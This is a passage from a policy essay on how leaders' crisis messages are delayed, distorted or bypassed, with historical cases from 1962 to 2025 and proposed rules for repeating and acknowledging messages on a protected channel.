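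Dictation by telephone may have introduced a wrong word into the text. In the published *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), Brezhnev complains that Israel has "embarked on the road to defeat". Israel was winning, so this makes little sense. "Deceit" would fit the rest of the paragraph and sounds like "defeat" on a telephone. This is only a guess, and the threat was clear without that sentence, but a Russian original attached to the English would have shown which word was meant.

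Nixon also may not have received the message in time. The National Security Archive says he did not see it until the next day and that Kissinger and other officials wrote the reply in his name, but Nixon claimed in his memoirs that he had asked for a meeting to plan a firm response. Using the hotline might not have prevented this, because its messages also went through his staff.

An ambassador is one more person who can delay a message. Sergei Khrushchev describes how, on 26 October 1962, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington drafted a telegram about a possible deal and took it to Ambassador Dobrynin to sign. Dobrynin kept it for more than three hours and returned it unsigned. Sergei Khrushchev thinks the telegram would have complicated Dobrynin's own talks with Robert Kennedy.

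### Convenience and secrecy

In March 2025 Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, revealed that Mike Waltz, the US national security adviser, had accidentally added him to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The vice-president, the defence secretary and other senior officials were discussing air strikes on the Houthis in Yemen there, and the defence secretary posted launch times before the attack. No foreign leader took part, so the chat did not bypass a crisis channel between leaders. It does show that a president's senior officials can choose a commercial app for sensitive discussions even when they have a secure system.

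The officials were not short of time. In the messages that The Atlantic published, the vice-president suggested waiting a month, and another official agreed that nothing urgent was driving the schedule. Waltz told the group that a document was on their classified computers, so the secure system was working that day. The officials used Signal because it was on the phones they carried. A faster secure system would probably not have changed that unless they could have carried it too.

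Leaders like private phones for much the same reason. According to Miller, Trump said in June 2018 that he had given Kim Jong Un "a very direct number" so that either could call if there was a problem. Miller doubts that this would be reliable in a crisis. On 27 October 1962, Robert Kennedy gave Dobrynin a direct telephone number at the White House for an urgent answer, according to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, so speed clearly mattered. Speed matters less in most text messages between leaders. In January 2026, Trump published a private text in which Emmanuel Macron, the French president, raised Greenland and other subjects. Macron had written in English, so there was no translator to avoid.

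NBC News reported in May 2025, citing unnamed officials, that Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff had relied on the Kremlin's interpreters in three meetings with Putin that year. If so, he had no one of his own in the room to notice if an interpreter changed a condition or softened a threat. Bringing an American interpreter would not have lengthened the meetings, which went on for hours. Why he didn't bring one is not publicly known. The reason might have been informality, a wish to keep the group small, or poor preparation.

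Secrecy is a more serious motive because a strict rule can make it stronger. In October 1962 Robert Kennedy discussed the missiles in Turkey with Dobrynin in person. Neither President Kennedy's letter of 27 October nor Khrushchev's acceptance mentioned them, so both leaders could present the bargain as simpler than it was. Under clause 8 of the draft rule, staff would keep every version of a message and log everyone who handled it. A president who wanted to make a concession without leaving proof would therefore have good reason to send an envoy instead.

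A rule could forbid going around the channel, but probably shouldn't. The private talks helped to end the crisis, and a leader who needs to make a deniable offer will find a way to make one. A rule would be more useful if it protected the written message that accompanies such an offer, so that the other side knows exactly what the leader is prepared to say on the record.

### Calls that nobody answers

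The United States shot down a Chinese balloon off its own coast on 4 February 2023. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day, and Beijing refused. This was a military link rather than a line between presidents, but no translator or machine could have prevented the refusal.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, attributes such silences to the Chinese system, in which junior officers have little freedom to act on their own when dealing with Americans. She says nobody wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has consulted the relevant parts of the party and the state and settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". In 2023 the Chinese defence ministry instead blamed the Americans, saying that shooting down the balloon had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The two explanations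 could both be true. Freeman's implies that the caller has to wait for a decision, while the ministry's, if sincere, implies that China had already decided not to talk.

The 14 minutes of translation is 1% of the wait if a reply takes one day, and about 0.3% if it takes three. Even the slower procedure, in which two translators compare their versions, would add only 39 minutes. Replacing the translators would therefore gain almost nothing for an American official who wanted a faster answer from Beijing, or for an official in Beijing whose leaders had not yet met.

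This case is also a reason to prefer text to calls. When Beijing refused Austin's call, it never heard what he wanted to say. A written message can arrive and be translated without anyone in Beijing having to decide whether to talk, and the leaders can then discuss its exact words. A government could still refuse to open the message, but a duty officer risks less by passing on a letter than by taking an American's call.

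Some rivals answer quickly, as Kosygin did in 1967, but fast exchanges have a drawback too. Miller cites Simon and Simon's finding that in June 1967 leaders overlooked an important meeting between diplomats because reports of it arrived more slowly than hotline messages.

Founders Pledge recommends research into why China does not answer in a crisis, and Steins lists refusal to respond among the main ways crisis communication fails. For the link between Washington and Beijing, such research seems a better use of effort than shortening the translation.

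### A simple break-even

An official's choice can be put roughly as follows. The official goes around the channel when

*d × c > r*

where *d* is the extra delay in minutes, *c* is how costly each minute feels, and *r* is how risky the other route feels. To compare them, let one point be the cost of a minute's delay in a slow crisis. A felt risk of 60 then means that the official would accept an hour's delay in a slow crisis to avoid using the other route.

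The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates. In both columns the choice is between waiting for a human translation and using a machine.

| | Illustration A: a crisis lasting days | Illustration B: a missile may be in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Extra delay | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Felt cost per minute | 1 point | 20 points |
| Felt cost of waiting | 14 points | 280 points |
| Felt risk of the other route | 60 points | 60 points |
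| What the official does | Waits for the translator | Uses the machine |
| Longest delay the official would accept | 60 minutes | 3 minutes |

In illustration B, hiring faster translators doesn't help much. If they worked twice as fast, the delay would fall to about 7 minutes, which is still a loss of 140 points. Shortening the message helps much more. A translator needs about 75 seconds for the 25-word warning of an accidental launch described earlier, which would mean a loss of 25 points, so the official would wait for the translation.

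Officials would have more reason to leave the channel for the telephone than for machine translation. A written exchange with human translation at both ends takes 72 minutes, while a call between leaders who are ready to talk takes 8. In illustration A, the official would telephone because the 64 minutes saved outweigh a felt risk equivalent to 60 minutes. With machine translation at both ends, the written exchange would take 44 minutes and a call would save only 36, so the official would stay with text. A strict rule against machine translation could therefore push leaders towards calls, where an interpreter has no time to check anything. But this depends on how quickly they can arrange the call. If that takes half an hour, the call saves only 34 minutes even against human translation, so the official would write.

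The formula also leaves something out. If the delay were zero, nobody would ever go around the channel, yet Dobrynin telephoned when the hotline was available, and Waltz's group chatted about a strike that some of them thought could wait a month. A better version adds *b* for whatever else makes the other route attractive, such as habit, convenience or secrecy:

*d × c + b > r*

If *b* is 70 points and *r* is 60, the official would go around even an instant channel.

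The felt risk can also be far lower than the real risk. Someone who has used Signal every day for years may put the risk at 10 points, and so would not wait 14 minutes even in a slow crisis. Officials also tend to count the risk of being caught, while much of the real risk falls on the leader who reads a distorted message. Telling staff about impostors who have reached ministers by ordinary telephone and video call would be an easy way to raise *r*.

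### Keeping messages on the channel

The most useful remedy assumes that people will sometimes break the rule, and requires anyone who sends a message by another route to repeat it in full on the protected channel. Kennedy's staff did something close to this in 1962 when they cabled his reply of 27 October to Moscow, gave the text to the Soviet embassy and released it to the press, according to *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (Kennedy, 1962). In October 1973 Kissinger's deputy, Brent Scowcroft, also had copies of messages already sent to Moscow delivered by hand to Dobrynin.

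> Clause 11. If a leader sends the other leader a message outside the protected channel, staff repeat it in full on the channel within an hour. After a call, they send in writing every offer, demand, warning and deadline their leader gave. Each repeat states when and how the first version was sent, and whether anything has changed.

The last sentence is there because on 27 October 1962 Kennedy's advisers had two letters and did not know which to answer. A repeat that arrived late and without a label could cause the same confusion. For calls and meetings, Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests a further check, in which each side writes down what it thinks the two agreed. If Witkoff had sent Putin a written account of each conversation, the Kremlin could have corrected any errors, though it could also have changed the account in its own favour.

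Clause 11 still allows telephone calls, but it limits how long a leader has to rely on an interpreter's version or a news agency's sentence. It would work even if people went around the channel out of habit or convenience. It would not help if their motive were secrecy, because a leader who sends an envoy to avoid leaving a record will not want to repeat the offer in writing.

When time is short, a brief alert written by a person can arrive before the full translation. Clause 4 already allows a spoken alert. A written one would take perhaps two minutes. In illustration B, that delay subtracts 40 points, which is too few to make the official leave the channel. A fixed form would prevent some mistakes, and it should include a box for the time zone. When Khrushchev heard that Kennedy would speak at five o'clock, he asked whose time that was, and a general answered "Moscow time". Sergei Khrushchev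 suspects that the general may have made this up.

The same meeting shows both the value and the danger of an alert. Khrushchev's aide Oleg Troyanovsky read out the main points of a message from Castro from his own notes, while the text was still at the Foreign Ministry. Castro seemed to be proposing a nuclear first strike, and Troyanovsky warned that the full text would make it easier to tell what he really meant. Without waiting for it, Khrushchev ordered his commander in Cuba to let nobody near the missiles. This was a sensible precaution whatever Castro had meant, and Khrushchev could have reversed it. Answering Castro or threatening somebody on the basis of Troyanovsky's notes would have been much riskier. Staff could print a reminder on every alert that the leader should not reply until the full translation arrives.

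Khrushchev was also willing to listen to a long text under pressure. Earlier in the meeting, when he already feared an invasion, he had Troyanovsky read Kennedy's letter aloud in full, which took about half an hour. This counts against the assumption that leaders in a crisis will accept only summaries, though not every leader would sit through such a long reading.

Drills and routine use address the risk that officials will go around the channel out of habit. The hourly tests of the Washington–Moscow link give practice only to operators and translators, but the official most likely to go around the channel is a national security adviser who has never used it. Advisers should therefore occasionally have to answer a test message at 3 a.m. without using a phone. Chatham House likewise advises governments to practise their internal communication before a crisis.

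Leaders could also use the channel for routine letters, such as congratulations or plans for a summit. Dobrynin's route worked in 1973 partly because he and Kissinger used it all the time. Routine use builds habits but doesn't guarantee an answer. The line between North and South Korea carries daily messages, according to Miller, but it has gone dead in periods of tension. At present, the arrival of a message is itself a sign that something is wrong. Frequent routine messages would weaken that signal, but an agreed word at the top of urgent ones would restore most of it.

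It is better to allow exceptions that officials must record than to impose a ban they quietly ignore. Clause 9 lets the leader permit a machine translation when no translator is available, and a similar exception could cover the route a message takes. An official who used a private phone would note when, why and what was said, and a supervisor would review the entry the next day. In the Signal chat, by contrast, Waltz had set some messages to delete themselves. If staff logged private phone use every time a message arrived at night, the government would know that the night shift needed fixing. However, people who want secrecy will not fill in the log, and an exception that is too easy to claim will soon become normal practice. Supervisors should therefore review every entry, even if the punishment is mild.

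Analysts who are never allowed to use a language model on a leader's message have a reason to do it secretly. They would have much less reason if they could use one once the leader had read the full text, a wait of about 20 minutes. The delay would be easy to enforce, because the duty officer could record when the leader finished reading and only then copy the text to the analysts' system. But if staff find the machine translation good enough, they may begin to ask why they cannot have it first. Chatham House warns that relying too heavily on machine translation, without people who know the language and culture well, could lead to serious misreadings. Analysts are more likely to notice a misreading if they also read the human translation.

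None of these remedies makes a silent government answer. A small reciprocal promise might help if Freeman's explanation is right:

> Clause 12. The duty officer acknowledges every message from the other leader within ten minutes, in agreed words and without asking for instructions. The acknowledgement says only that the message has arrived and that staff are taking it to the leader.

Because the leadership would have approved the words in advance, a junior officer could send them without having to decide anything. Washington would know that its message had arrived and could wait for the answer without trying other routes. Beijing could still stay silent on purpose, but after signing such a clause it could no longer blame its silence on slow bureaucracy.
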